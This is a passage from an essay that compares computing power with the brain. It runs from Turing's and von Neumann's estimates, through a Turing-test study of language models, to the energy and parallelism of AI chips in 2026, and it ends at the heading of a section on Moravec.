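In a five-minute game the machine could have carried out about 170,000 instructions. If each fetched one 40-digit number, the machine would have read fewer than 7 million, or less than 1 percent, of the billion digits Turing wanted it to have. This might not have mattered for a program that looked up only what it needed, but the programs that eventually played the game well work quite differently.

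Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), ran a version close to Turing's. Each interrogator chatted for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time, then decided which was the human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators chose it over the person 73 percent of the time, so they were right in only 27 percent of games, far below Turing's 70 percent. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 still won a little over a third of its games, which would have satisfied his prediction.

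A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. For each token, it does about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter (a number learned in training that the model uses for that token). OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5, but a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion operations per token, or 2 trillion operations per second if it writes ten tokens a second. The Manchester machine multiplied more slowly than it added, but even if it had done every operation at its addition speed, it would have needed more than eleven years to write a single token.

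The estimate depends on the size of the model and how fast it has to write. Jones and Bergen also tested Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. With the persona, it passed for the human 56 percent of the time. Ten tokens per second is faster than people type, so one per second would be more realistic.

| Active parameters | Tokens per second | Operations per second | Compared with the Manchester machine |
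| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 405 billion | 10 | 8 trillion | 15 billion times as many |
| 100 billion | 10 | 2 trillion | 3.6 billion times |
| 100 billion | 1 | 200 billion | 360 million times |
| 1 billion | 1 | 2 billion | 3.6 million times |

The last row shows how far one can push the assumptions in Turing's favor. I would not expect a model that small to do as well as the two above, but its requirement is still millions of times more than the Manchester machine could manage.

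Computers closed this gap partly through faster parts and partly through parallel work. A current AI chip takes around 2 billion steps per second, 20,000 times as many as the Manchester machine's 100,000. To reach 2 trillion operations per second, it must complete about 1,000 operations per step, whereas the Manchester machine needed 180 steps for one operation. The chip therefore does about 180,000 times as much in each step. Most of the improvement came from this second factor, which a ratio between single components leaves out. Turing's storage estimate was also too low, though by less. At 16 binary digits per parameter, 100 billion parameters need 1.6 trillion digits, 1,600 times his 10⁹.

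These figures apply to language models, and some other kind of program might need far less computing. Jones and Bergen also tested ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that uses simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions. It passed for the human in 23 percent of games, so interrogators were right 77 percent of the time, only seven points above the 70 percent in Turing's prediction. ELIZA originally ran on an IBM computer that was several hundred times faster than the Manchester machine and was shared with other users. A somewhat better program of this kind might bring interrogators down to 70 percent on very modest hardware. Turing's inference could then be nearly right for the weak standard he set, but wrong by a factor of billions for the models that interrogators mistake for people more than half the time.

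## The Silliman lectures, published in 1958

Von Neumann last compared neurons with switching elements in *The Computer & the Brain* (1958). He estimated that artificial components were 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than neurons, up from the 5,000 times he had used in 1949. He still expected neurons to perform about 10,000 times as many actions as artificial components of the same total size or power, because neurons were so small and used so little energy. But he warned that fast serial work and slow parallel work cannot always replace each other, so the comparison cannot be reduced to a single figure.

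The book is an unfinished set of lectures. According to the preface by von Neumann's wife, Klara, reproduced in MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*, Yale University invited him early in 1955 to give the Silliman Lectures in spring 1956. He had just joined the US Atomic Energy Commission, so he asked to speak for one week instead of the usual two and planned to cover the subject more fully in a manuscript. In August he developed severe shoulder pain, which was found to be caused by bone cancer. By March 1956 he could not travel, and Yale offered to have someone else read the lectures. He took the manuscript into the hospital in April and died the following February without finishing it. Peters (2018), in *The Computer Never Was a Brain*, mistakenly writes that he gave the lectures at Yale.

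### Fifteen milliseconds to recover

Von Neumann wrote that relays had taken about a hundredth of a second per elementary logical action. Vacuum tubes cut this to between 1 and 10 microseconds, and in extreme cases to a quarter of a microsecond. Transistors and other solid-state devices had started at around a microsecond, and he thought they would probably reach a tenth of a microsecond or better. To compare them with neurons, he assumed that tubes and transistors in large machines could act once every 0.1 to 1 microseconds, including the time they needed to recover.

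Von Neumann again considered timing the neuron by either its synaptic delay, a few ten-thousandths of a second, or its recovery time, about 15 milliseconds. As before, he preferred the recovery time, now on grounds of "machine economy". He reckoned that the synaptic delay took up only 1 or 2 percent of the recovery time, which works out to 0.15 to 0.3 milliseconds.

The book does not explain why its recovery time of 15 milliseconds is three times the 1949 figure of 5 milliseconds. The most likely explanation is that the definition changed. The book still gives 5 milliseconds as the time after which a neuron can fire again if the stimulus is significantly stronger than usual, while 15 milliseconds is the time to full recovery. By present-day figures, most neurons recover fully in 3 to 4 milliseconds, though some need up to 15.

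Von Neumann rounded 15 milliseconds to a hundredth of a second, which gave him a machine lead of 10,000 to 100,000. Without the rounding, and with the other two times for comparison, the leads are:

| Neuron's time | Part that acts in 1 microsecond | Part that acts in 0.1 microseconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synaptic delay, 0.3 milliseconds | 300 | 3,000 |
| Partial recovery, 5 milliseconds | 5,000 | 50,000 |
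| Full recovery, 15 milliseconds | 15,000 | 150,000 |

The choice of time for the neuron changes the result by a factor of 50, compared with a factor of 10 for the choice of machine part. Von Neumann's account of nerve signals supports the middle row for a neuron that is firing rapidly. He wrote that nerves usually transmit 50 to 200 pulses per second, and the upper rate means one pulse every 5 milliseconds. A strong stimulus can produce this rate because it makes the cell fire again before the cell has fully recovered.

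### Size and energy

Von Neumann next compared the sizes of the parts in two ways. First, he repeated his 1948 comparison of a neuron's membrane with the gap between a tube's cathode and grid. He now put the membrane at a few tenths of a micron and the gap at between a few tenths of a millimeter and one millimeter. For a transistor, he tripled the distance between two of its contacts to allow for the material around them, which gave a little under a tenth of a millimeter. Neurons were therefore about 1,000 times smaller in length.

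Von Neumann also compared how tightly the parts could be packed. About 10 billion neurons fit into a brain of roughly a liter, so each occupies a ten-millionth of a cubic centimeter. A few thousand transistors filled one or a few cubic feet, or 10 to 100 cubic centimeters each, which is 100 million to a billion times the volume per neuron. The cube root of that ratio is about 500 to 1,000, and he was pleased that it agreed with the direct measurement. The book gives the direct measurement here as 100 instead of 1,000, apparently a slip that he did not live to correct. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland repeat the figure of 100 in their foreword to the 2000 edition. As in 1948, the agreement depends on an overestimate of the membrane's thickness.

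Von Neumann divided the brain's power, which he took as 10 watts, among 10 billion neurons and got a billionth of a watt each. In 1949 he had used 25 watts for the brain. A transistor used as little as a tenth of a watt, 100 million times as much as a neuron, and a vacuum tube used 5 to 10 watts. He gave the neuron's advantage as a factor of 100 million to a billion, the same as for volume. This is right for transistors but too low for tubes, which on his figures used 5 to 10 billion times as much power as a neuron.

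### The brain's lead of 10,000

Von Neumann then combined the two comparisons. If neurons are 100 million to a billion times smaller than artificial parts, or use that much less power, and artificial parts are 10,000 to 100,000 times faster, then neurons can perform about 10,000 times as many actions in the same time as artificial parts with the same total size or power use.

This differs from his 1949 estimate that the nervous system could do 200 times as much as a computer. That estimate compared a whole brain with a whole machine, whereas a set of transistors using as much power as the brain would contain only 100. Von Neumann did not repeat the comparison of whole systems, but the book gives the figures needed for it. Large machines had 3,000 to 30,000 active parts. With 10 billion neurons and a speed ratio of 10,000 to 100,000, the brain could do between 3 and 300 times as much as such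 a machine.

The figure of 10,000 also doesn't reflect the large difference between tubes and transistors. Von Neumann got it by dividing one range by another, low end by low end and high end by high end. Calculating the energy comparison separately for tubes and transistors gives a much wider spread. The last two rows use his forecast that switching times would fall to between 1 and 10 nanoseconds within a decade, which the fastest circuits of the late 1960s achieved.

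| Machine part | Power compared with a neuron | Speed compared with a neuron | Brain's lead per watt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tube, 10 watts, 1 microsecond | 10 billion times | 10,000 times | 1 million |
| Transistor, 0.1 watts, 1 microsecond | 100 million | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Transistor, 0.1 watts, 0.1 microseconds | 100 million | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Forecast part, 0.1 watts, 10 nanoseconds | 100 million | 1 million | 100 |
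| Forecast part, 0.1 watts, 1 nanosecond | 100 million | 10 million | 10 |

Von Neumann did not point out that, on his own forecast, faster switching alone would nearly close the gap in about ten years, without any reduction in the power each part used.

Beyond transistors, von Neumann expected "other devices", which he did not describe, to take machines below a tenth of a microsecond. He may have been thinking of his own scheme for representing digits with microwave signals. *A New Concept in Computing* explains the scheme, for which he applied for a patent in 1954. Microwaves were attractive for their large bandwidth, at a time when the operating times of existing devices, the travel time of signals and the distortion of pulses all limited a computer's speed.

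The figure of 10,000 is also weak because it depends on every neuron firing as often as its recovery time allows. In his 1949 energy calculation, von Neumann had used the neuron's average activity instead. If the average neuron fires once a second, the brain performs 10 billion actions a second on 10 watts. A hundred transistors using the same power, each acting a million times a second, perform 100 million. The brain's lead is then only a factor of 100, although this still depends on every transistor being busy all the time, which was never true in practice.

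### Parallel brains and serial machines

Von Neumann also reasoned that natural parts favor a system with many slow elements, while artificial parts favor one with fewer, faster elements. He therefore expected that large, efficient natural systems such as the brain would tend to be highly parallel, taking in as many items as they can at once and processing them together. Large, efficient computers would tend to be serial, doing things one at a time, or at least not many at a time.

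This is an argument about the economical use of parts. If each part is bulky, expensive and very fast, a designer gets the most out of it by using it repeatedly, as von Neumann had done in the plan for EDVAC. If parts are tiny and slow, it is easy to add more of them. Because the most efficient design depends on the kind of part, the prediction for machines depends on their parts staying large and using a lot of power.

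His remaining conclusion undermines the 10,000-fold lead. Dividing the advantage in size by the disadvantage in speed gives a fair "figure of merit" only if parallel and serial work are freely interchangeable, and von Neumann said they are not. When steps depend on one another, making a serial procedure parallel may be impossible or may require a different method.

Going from parallel to serial almost always takes more memory, because the machine has to store early results while it works on the rest. Suppose, using the book's own numbers, that one transistor, 100,000 times faster than a neuron, does the work of 100,000 neurons in turn. The machine must keep track of which neurons are firing, which takes at least 100,000 binary digits. A computer of the time typically had a memory of 100,000 to a million digits. Fast memory built from tubes or transistors needed about four of them per digit,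 so storing the neurons' states this way would take about 400,000 parts, four times as many as giving each neuron its own transistor.

Magnetic cores could store the digits with far less equipment, but they took 5 to 15 microseconds to deliver a number, 50 to 150 times as long as a transistor needs to act. A transistor would therefore be idle most of the time unless each number contained the states of many neurons that the transistor needed next. Von Neumann concluded that machines would probably need more memory than brains, and that the two would differ widely in their logical organization.

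In their foreword, the Churchlands avoid the problem of conversion by imagining a machine that keeps the brain's parallel layout. They argue that an electronic copy of a brain, synapse for synapse, would run about a million times faster because its parts are electronic, and could complete a year's train of thought in thirty seconds. Von Neumann never drew this conclusion, and it would have been hard to take seriously with the parts he knew. Ten billion transistors, one per neuron, would have used a gigawatt and filled 100,000 to a million cubic meters. Light takes 0.15 to 0.33 microseconds to cross a cube of that size, longer than the fastest transistors took to switch. A machine's size can therefore limit its speed, and von Neumann's method leaves this out because it treats size and speed as separate factors.

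### Is a neuron one switching element?

All these figures count each neuron as one switching element. Von Neumann first defended this using much the same idealized neuron as in 1945. A neuron that receives input from two others performs the logical operation "and" if it fires only when both are active, or "or" if one is enough. He called the nervous system digital "prima facie", meaning at first sight, and then discussed the complications for several pages.

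Most neurons receive signals through many synapses, sometimes hundreds. Like McCulloch, von Neumann suspected that the particular combination of signals matters as well as their number, because of where the synapses sit on the cell. A neuron adds up signals that arrive within a short period, and earlier signals may still have a partial effect after that. Some fibers in the optic nerve respond only to changes in the level of light.

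Von Neumann admitted that these complications might have no function. If they do have one, a neuron is more than one active part, and he thought it might be necessary to count synapses instead of neurons, which would multiply the number of parts by 10 to 100. Neuroscientists now think that a typical neuron has thousands of synapses, so his factor was probably too low if every synapse should be counted.

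In his 1949 Illinois lectures, von Neumann had answered the same objection without giving numbers. Specialists had told him that a nerve cell is a delicate continuous device. He replied that tubes and relays also have continuous properties, and that what matters is how a part behaves in normal use. This is a reasonable test, but he conceded that nerve cells do not usually pass it, because their firing frequency varies continuously with the strength of the stimulus.

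Counting synapses would raise the brain's advantage per unit of size or energy from a factor of 10,000 to between 100,000 and a million. It would also reduce the machine's advantage in speed, though von Neumann did not discuss this. Combining a hundred signals with two-input elements takes at least seven layers in sequence. If a neuron combines a hundred signals before it fires, the machine needs at least seven switching times to do the same, and its speed advantage falls from 10,000–100,000 to at most about 1,400–14,000.

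Readers disagree about how far von Neumann's doubts went. The Churchlands describe the brain as "a massively parallel analog machine" and say that he suggested this. Understanding Society's *Von Neumann on the brain* objects that he never credited the brain's performance to its analog features. Von Neumann's text mostly supports the objection, since he thought the nervous system was probably still mainly digital, perhaps with some analog processes mixed in. Peters is also right that most of the comparison concerns differences between brains and computers, particularly in the last pages.

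### Why the brain's calculations must be short

Those pages concern what von Neumann called depth, the number of operations that must be done one after another to reach a result. Computers of the time worked at great depth. In an extreme case, a machine performing an operation every 20 microseconds for 48 hours on one problem would complete nearly 10 billion operations. If each needed the result of the last, a chain of neurons taking 0.3 milliseconds per operation would need a month to complete them, even if one neuron could do a whole addition or multiplication.

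Von Neumann based his argument on precision and hardly mentioned speed. Later steps in a calculation can amplify earlier errors. An error that grows by 5 percent at each step becomes a billion times larger after 425 steps, so computers carried ten or twelve decimal digits even when the answer needed only three. The nervous system also has complicated arithmetic to do, such as regulating temperature and pressure, so by analogy it should need similar precision. He stated this conclusion to point out its "absolute implausibility", since nerves represent a quantity by how often they fire, and at 50 to 200 pulses per second this can give only two or three decimal digits.

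His explanation was that the brain performs far fewer steps in sequence. His example of an error that grows 5 percent per step gives an idea of how few. An error of one part in a hundred grows to one part in ten after about 47 steps, and an error of one part in a thousand does so after about 94. He also cited the retina, which substantially reorganizes an image through only three successive synapses before passing it on to the optic nerve.

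The argument from precision is weaker for logic than for arithmetic, because low precision rules out long calculations with continuously varying quantities but not long chains of yes-or-no decisions. Errors grow only if each step passes them on, and a switching element restores its output to a clean yes or no. Neurons might do something similar, and von Neumann had himself shown how to keep a signal reliable using many unreliable parts.

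A better reason to expect little depth in both cases is that people react too quickly for slow neurons to take many steps, as Luo argued in Nautilus using the example of tennis. In their forewords, the Churchlands and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both attribute this argument to von Neumann, but the book itself never compares the speed of neurons with how long people take to do something.

The psychologist David Rumelhart compares neuron speed with switching speed in *The Architecture of Mind*. Perceiving something, recalling a memory or understanding a sentence takes about a second, and neurons work in milliseconds, so he concludes that any explanation of these abilities should need no more than about a hundred steps in sequence. He credits the idea to Jerome Feldman, who called it the "100-step program" constraint in 1985. A hundred steps in a second allows about 10 milliseconds per step.

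Von Neumann's figures happen to support that estimate. If a neuron signals a quantity by its firing frequency, the next cell needs at least two spikes to detect it. At 50 to 200 spikes per second, the spikes come 5 to 20 milliseconds apart, which allows 50 to 200 steps per second. If the synaptic delay were the only limit, more than 3,000 steps per second would be possible. The lower limit is not strict, since a group of neurons firing together could signal a quantity sooner than one neuron can.

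Shannon, who summarized the lectures shortly before they appeared, wrote that some computer calculations have a depth of 10 million steps or more. At a hundred steps per second, a brain would need at least 28 hours for one of these. He added that the problems brains face are much less sequential than those people give to computers, so brains may rarely need such depth.

People can do long calculations, but slowly and usually on paper. Von Neumann suggested that the mathematics we use consciously may be a secondary language, built on a different one that the brain itself uses. He compared this to a program that makes one computer imitate another, where one instruction for the imitated machine may take many on the real one. If the comparison is right, a person's speed at arithmetic is a poor guide to how fast the brain does the work it is organized for.

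## Von Neumann's figures and conclusions against the chips of 2026

Engineers met von Neumann's ten-year forecast for switching speeds, and machines later overtook the brain in actions per watt. A transistor in a 2026 AI chip uses about 35 times as much power as a neuron but can act about 22 million times as often. In von Neumann's 1958 figures, the power ratio was 100 million. He was right that brains do much of their work in parallel. He expected efficient machines to be mostly serial, but the machines that now run AI perform millions of operations at once.

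### The forecast for the 1960s

Von Neumann, writing in 1955 or 1956, expected switching times to fall to between 1 and 10 nanoseconds within a decade. Motorola was selling logic circuits with a delay of about 8 nanoseconds by 1962 and about 4 by 1966, and it reached 1 nanosecond in 1968. The CDC 6600, the world's fastest computer when it appeared in 1964, used transistor circuits with a delay of about 5 nanoseconds.

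The 6600's clock step lasted 100 nanoseconds, long enough for a signal to pass through about twenty circuits in turn. But von Neumann's forecast was for a single elementary logical action, so the delay of one circuit is the right figure to compare with it.

Each of the 6600's transistors used something like a tenth of a watt, as von Neumann had assumed for his own day. That was 100 million times as much power as a neuron uses, but the transistor acted 2 million times faster, so the brain was ahead by a factor of 50 per watt, down from at least 1,000 when he wrote. The machine also had about 400,000 transistors, over ten times as many as the largest machines he described. Its ten arithmetic and logic units could work at the same time, so the fastest computer was already moving away from the serial design he expected.

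### Why clock rates levelled off

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, ran at about 740,000 steps per second. By late 2004 the company's Pentium 4 had reached 3.8 billion, so clock rates had doubled about every 2.7 years. The fastest desktop processors of 2026 reach about 6 billion, and only in short bursts, whereas at the earlier pace they would now exceed a trillion.

Heat was the cause. A transistor uses energy whenever it charges or discharges the wires and other transistors connected to it. This takes roughly *αCV²f* of power, where *C* is the capacitance (how much charge the connected parts hold per volt), *V* is the voltage, *f* is the clock rate and *α* is the fraction of clock steps on which the transistor switches.

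In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink transistors without making chips hotter. If every length shrinks to 0.7 of its old value, twice as many transistors fit in the same area, and the capacitance of each also falls to 0.7 of its old value. If the voltage falls by the same proportion, the clock rate can rise by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 40 percent, and each transistor uses 0.7 × 0.7² ÷ 0.7 = 0.49 times as much power. The same area then gives off about as much heat as before. If the voltage stays the same and the clock rate still rises by 40 percent, each transistor uses as much power as before (0.7 ÷ 0.7 = 1), so the same area gives off twice the heat.

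Supply voltages fell from 5 volts in the early 1990s to a little over 1 volt in 2004, and have fallen only slightly since because transistors leak. A transistor that is switched off still lets a small current through, and this current grows about tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts that designers lower the threshold voltage, at which the transistor turns on. Designers could not keep lowering the threshold without wasting a large part of the chip's power, and with a fixed threshold, a lower supply voltage makes the transistor slower.

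The 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 gave off up to 115 watts from little more than a square centimeter of silicon. Intel cancelled a 4 GHz version in October 2004 and began selling chips with two processors the following year. Two slower processors can do more work than one fast one for the same power. A processor that runs 20 percent slower can usually run at a lower voltage, and if the voltage also falls by 20 percent, the power falls to 0.8³, or about half, of what it was. Two such processors use about as much power as one at full speed and can do 1.6 times as much work if the work divides evenly between them.

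AI chips take this trade further and run at less than half the burst rate of a fast desktop processor. AMD lists a peak of 2.4 billion steps per second for its Instinct MI455X, launched in July 2026. According to SemiAnalysis, which studies the chip industry, Nvidia's competing Rubin chip has a clock rate 25 percent above its predecessor's 1.9 billion, or about 2.4 billion. Even at these rates, extra speed takes substantial power. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*, Nvidia raised Rubin's clock rate and memory speed before launch, and the chip's power rating rose from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts.

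### The 1958 comparison with a chip of 2026

AMD's Instinct MI350P suits a repeat of von Neumann's comparison because AMD publishes all the figures the method needs. Manila Bulletin's *AMD launches Instinct MI350P PCIe GPUs* (2026) describes it as a card for running AI models in ordinary air-cooled servers. AMD lists 73 billion transistors, a maximum power of 600 watts and a peak clock rate of 2.2 billion steps per second. For the brain, the table uses 20 watts and the 86 billion neurons that Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues estimated in 2009. It keeps von Neumann's 1958 figure of a hundredth of a second for the neuron's time.

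| | Transistors in 1958 | AMD MI350P in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switching elements in the machine | 3,000 to 30,000 | 73 billion |
| Neurons in the brain | 10 billion | 86 billion |
| Power per switching element | 0.1 watts | 8.2 billionths of a watt |
| Power per neuron | 1 billionth of a watt | 0.23 billionths of a watt |
| Element's power compared with a neuron's | 100 million times | 35 times |
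| Element's volume compared with a neuron's | 100 million to 1 billion times | 1.2 times |
| Element's speed compared with a neuron's | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 22 million times |
| Actions per watt | Brain ahead by 1,000 to 10,000 | Chip ahead by 620,000 |

A neuron still uses less power than a transistor, but its advantage is tiny compared with what it was in 1958. Other chips give similar results. Microsoft's *Maia 200* lists over 140 billion transistors and 750 watts for the company's AI chip, so each transistor uses about 23 times as much power as a neuron. For Rubin, the factor is 29, based on the reported 2.3 kilowatts and Nvidia's count of 336 billion transistors.

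These factors are probably too high, because the power figures cover more than the transistors counted. The 600 watts for AMD's card also powers 144 gigabytes of memory on separate chips, which need one transistor for each of their 1.15 trillion bits. If we include those transistors, the average transistor on the card uses only about twice as much power as a neuron. The table leaves out the memory transistors because von Neumann counted memory separately.

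The neuron has lost its advantage in volume. Von Neumann's figures for volume included the space around the parts. The MI350P is 26.7 centimeters long, and a card of its standard height and thickness takes up about 1.2 liters, roughly the volume of a brain. Most of that space is for cooling, and the silicon is far smaller. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft's Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives the Maia 200 an area of 820 square millimeters, which leaves each transistor a square about 77 nanometers across. A neuron's share of the brain is a cube about 24 microns across, about 300 times as long on each side as the transistor's square. In 1958, von Neumann had found the neuron smaller by a factor of about 1,000 in length.

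The reversal in actions per watt comes much more from lower power than from higher speed. Since 1958, power per switching element has fallen by a factor of about 12 million, and the time per action by a factor of 220 to 2,200.

Von Neumann's comparison of whole systems reversed too. By his 1958 figures, the brain could do between 3 and 300 times as much as a large machine. The MI350P has nearly as many transistors as the brain has neurons, and each is 22 million times faster than a neuron, so the chip would be ahead by a factor of about 19 million. This number is a poor comparison of useful work because it treats one change of state in a transistor as equal to one spike, and even a simple "and" or "or" usually takes four to six transistors.

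### Energy per switching event and per spike

The table is calculated as if every neuron fired a hundred times a second and every transistor switched on every clock step, but neither happens. If the average neuron fires once a second, the brain produces 86 billion spikes a second on 20 watts, or 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules per spike. Lennie estimated that a cortical spike uses 2.2 billion molecules of ATP, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules. The two figures should differ more than this, because the first also includes the energy the brain uses to maintain its resting voltages.

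Dividing the chip's 600 watts among 73 billion transistors and 2.2 billion steps per second gives 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per transistor per step. AMD doesn't publish the share of transistors that switch on a typical step, but 1 to 10 percent is a plausible range. At those rates, each switching event uses between 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ and 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, and a spike uses 620,000 to 6.2 million times as much.

Low energy use per operation was one of the brain's clearest advantages when von Neumann calculated in 1949 that a vacuum tube used 200,000 times as much as a neuron. The transistors in 2026 chips now use far less energy per operation than a neuron does.

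Transistors are also much closer than neurons to the thermodynamic minimum of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for a choice between two alternatives. A switching event in the MI350P uses roughly 13,000 to 130,000 times the minimum, while a spike uses about 80 billion times. Von Neumann suspected that neurons use so much energy for the sake of reliability. Transistors are very reliable and use far less, so reliability alone is unlikely to explain the neuron's energy use. A neuron has to send its spike along its whole axon to thousands of synapses, whereas a transistor typically drives a short wire and a few other transistors.

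### Counting synapses instead of neurons

If a spike reaches thousands of synapses, it may be fairer to count synapses as the brain's active parts. Nautilus gives about 100 trillion connections for the human brain, so each synapse uses 0.2 trillionths of a watt. A transistor in the MI350P uses about 41,000 times as much, so the brain still has a large advantage in power per element. If each synapse can also act a hundred times a second, the chip's lead in actions per watt falls from 620,000 times to about 540 times.

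At the more realistic average of one spike per second, each synapse receives one signal per second, and the energy per signal is 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is still 500 to 5,000 times as much as a transistor uses to switch. But a synapse does more than a transistor. It passes the signal on with a strength that depends on past activity, and the receiving neuron adds the result to its other inputs. The nearest equivalent in an AI chip is one multiplication followed by one addition, which takes many transistors.

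AMD rates the MI350P at 4.6 quadrillion operations per second on four-bit numbers. A multiplication and an addition count as two operations, so the chip performs 2.3 quadrillion such pairs per second. Each pair uses 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules, almost the same as the energy per signal at a synapse. Rubin uses about half as much energy per pair, based on SemiAnalysis's figure of 35 quadrillion operations per second.

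This close match means little because it depends on the assumed firing rate. If the average neuron fires once every ten seconds, the energy per synaptic signal rises tenfold and the chip is more efficient. If it fires twice a second, the brain is 2.6 times as efficient as the MI350P. The chips also rarely sustain their peak rates. A synapse may be equivalent to more than one multiplication, or to much less than one, since many synapses often fail to pass on a signal. Estimates of the whole brain's computing power face the same difficulty. Still, any remaining advantage for the brain by this measure is far smaller than the factors of 100,000 to a million that von Neumann's figures implied when he considered counting synapses.

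### The hundred-step argument

The best-known argument that brains must be highly parallel is the hundred-step limit, which Rumelhart credited to Jerome Feldman. Feldman and Dana Ballard, computer scientists at the University of Rochester, had already made the argument in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982).

*Computing with structured connectionist networks*, a later paper by Feldman and others, considers tasks that take people about half a second, such as naming a picture or deciding whether a sound is an English noun. At 5 milliseconds per step, the brain has time for about a hundred steps in sequence. AI programs of the 1980s took millions of steps to do such tasks less well, so the brain cannot be running that kind of program on slower hardware.

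The limit applies to steps in sequence, not to total work. The brain's 86 billion neurons, firing once a second on average, produce about 43 billion spikes in the same half second.

A hundred steps is a generous estimate, because part of the half second goes on sensing the picture and moving the mouth. In 1996, Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot showed people photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked them to respond if they saw an animal. About 150 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, electrical recordings from the scalp differed depending on whether it contained an animal. That is enough time for 30 steps at 5 milliseconds each, or 15 at 10 milliseconds.

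When Feldman and Ballard wrote, it was reasonable to doubt that such a short program could recognize anything. Artificial neural networks have since removed much of that doubt. AlexNet, which won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, passes a picture through eight layers of artificial neurons, and the 2015 winner used 152. The units within a layer can be computed at the same time, so the number of layers is roughly the number of steps. These networks show that a method with about the right number of steps exists, though not that the brain uses the same method.

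We can infer little about slower thinking from the argument. A chess player who considers a move for ten minutes has time for 120,000 steps of 5 milliseconds. People also find it hard to do two demanding mental tasks at once, which suggests that some of this thinking is serial even though the neurons behind it work in parallel. Von Neumann's prediction holds for the brain's machinery, but it doesn't follow that every train of thought can run in parallel.

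### How machines became parallel

Von Neumann expected large machines to be mostly serial, and for several decades most computers were. Desktop computers generally had one processor until 2005. That processor often worked on a few instructions at once, but programmers wrote for it as if it executed them one at a time.

The alternative came from video games. To draw a picture, a computer has to work out the color of each point on the screen, and it can work out most of them independently. Makers of graphics chips therefore gave them many simple processors instead of one complicated one. In 2007 Nvidia released software called CUDA that made it much easier to use these chips for other calculations.

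Neural networks suited graphics chips well because all the neurons in a layer can be computed at the same time. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of learned weights and adds up the results. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet in less than a week on two graphics cards made for games, each with 512 small processors. Google then designed a chip for neural networks and began using it in 2015. It had 65,536 multipliers and ran at only 700 million cycles per second, about a fifth of the Pentium 4's clock rate in 2004.

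The chips of 2026 are far more parallel. The MI350P performs 4.6 quadrillion operations per second, or about 2 million per clock step. The larger MI455X has 256 processors, each with four units that can start the same operation on 32 sets of data every step, according to AMD. Separate circuits for multiplying blocks of numbers bring the total to nearly 17 million operations per step. AMD's rack of 72 of these chips can perform about 1.2 billion operations per step. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) puts the rack's power at more than 245 kilowatts, as much as 12,000 brains use.

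Von Neumann's prediction failed because it depended on fast parts staying large and using a lot of power. Transistors became tiny without becoming slow, so adding more of them became the more efficient way to get more work done. After 2005 it was nearly the only way, because clock rates had stopped rising. His reasoning about the economy of parts would have led him to today's designs if he had started with modern transistors.

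His warning that parallel and serial work are not freely interchangeable has held up better. The layers of a neural network have to run in order, since each needs the output of the one before. Nvidia says this leaves gaps in a chip's work when one part of a calculation waits for another to finish writing its results to memory. Its Rubin chip shortens these gaps by letting the later part start as soon as the data it needs arrive, but that part still has to wait for the data.

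He also expected machines to need more memory than brains, and memory is now one of the main limits on AI hardware. The MI350P can read 4 trillion bytes per second from its memory, so reading all 144 gigabytes once takes 36 milliseconds, or 79 million clock steps. To keep running at its peak rate, the chip would have to use each four-bit number it reads in 575 operations. Operators get closer to this by processing many users' requests together, so that one reading of a weight serves all of them. In the brain, a synapse both stores its strength and applies it, so stored values need to be moved much less for processing.

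### A textbook's changing verdict

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the most widely used textbook in the field, has compared computers with brains since its first edition in 1995. The neuron's cycle time in its table has always been a thousandth of a second. From the second edition onward, the computer's has been a billionth, and the ratio has stayed at a million. The conclusion nevertheless changed greatly:

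| Edition | Machine's rate per second | Brain's rate per second | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First, 1995 | 10⁵ neuron updates | 10¹⁴ | Brain a billion times faster at what it does |
| Second, 2003 | 10⁹ memory updates | 10¹⁴ | Brain 100,000 times faster at what it does |
| Third, 2010 | 10¹⁵ operations (supercomputer) | 10¹⁷ | Largest supercomputers similar to the brain in capacity |
| Fourth, 2020 | 10¹⁸ operations (supercomputer) | 10¹⁷ | Largest supercomputers match the brain on some measures |

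In the first two editions of their textbook, Russell and Norvig argued that computers were a million times faster in switching speed, but that the brain more than made up for this because all its neurons and synapses were active at once. A computer with one processor needed hundreds of steps to decide whether a single artificial neuron would fire. Once their comparison included supercomputers with thousands of processors, and later more, the same reasoning favored the computers. Computers caught up by running more processors in parallel, while their cycle times barely changed.

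The second edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* counted memory updates instead of the updates of simulated neurons counted in the first. A computer can update memory much faster, which probably accounts for much of the 10,000-fold change in the book's comparison of computers with the brain. The later figure of 10¹⁷ operations per second for the brain also appears to assume that each of 10¹⁴ synapses acts a thousand times a second. In the third edition (2010), Russell and Norvig noted that the brain does not seem to use all its neurons simultaneously. At one signal per synapse per second, the brain's figure would be 10¹⁴, and the supercomputer in that edition would have been ten times faster than the brain.

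## Moravec's move from neuron speed to whole-brain computing power

Hans Moravec, who built robots at Stanford and then at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to know how much computing power a machine needs to do what the brain does. He could learn little about that from the speed of a single neuron. His best-known estimate, from 1998, is 100 trillion instructions per second. He expected home computers to reach it before 2030, and by one reasonable measure they did so in the early 2020s. He also believed that machine intelligence would follow once such hardware was cheap. The evidence for this second claim is more mixed.

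### A million computers short

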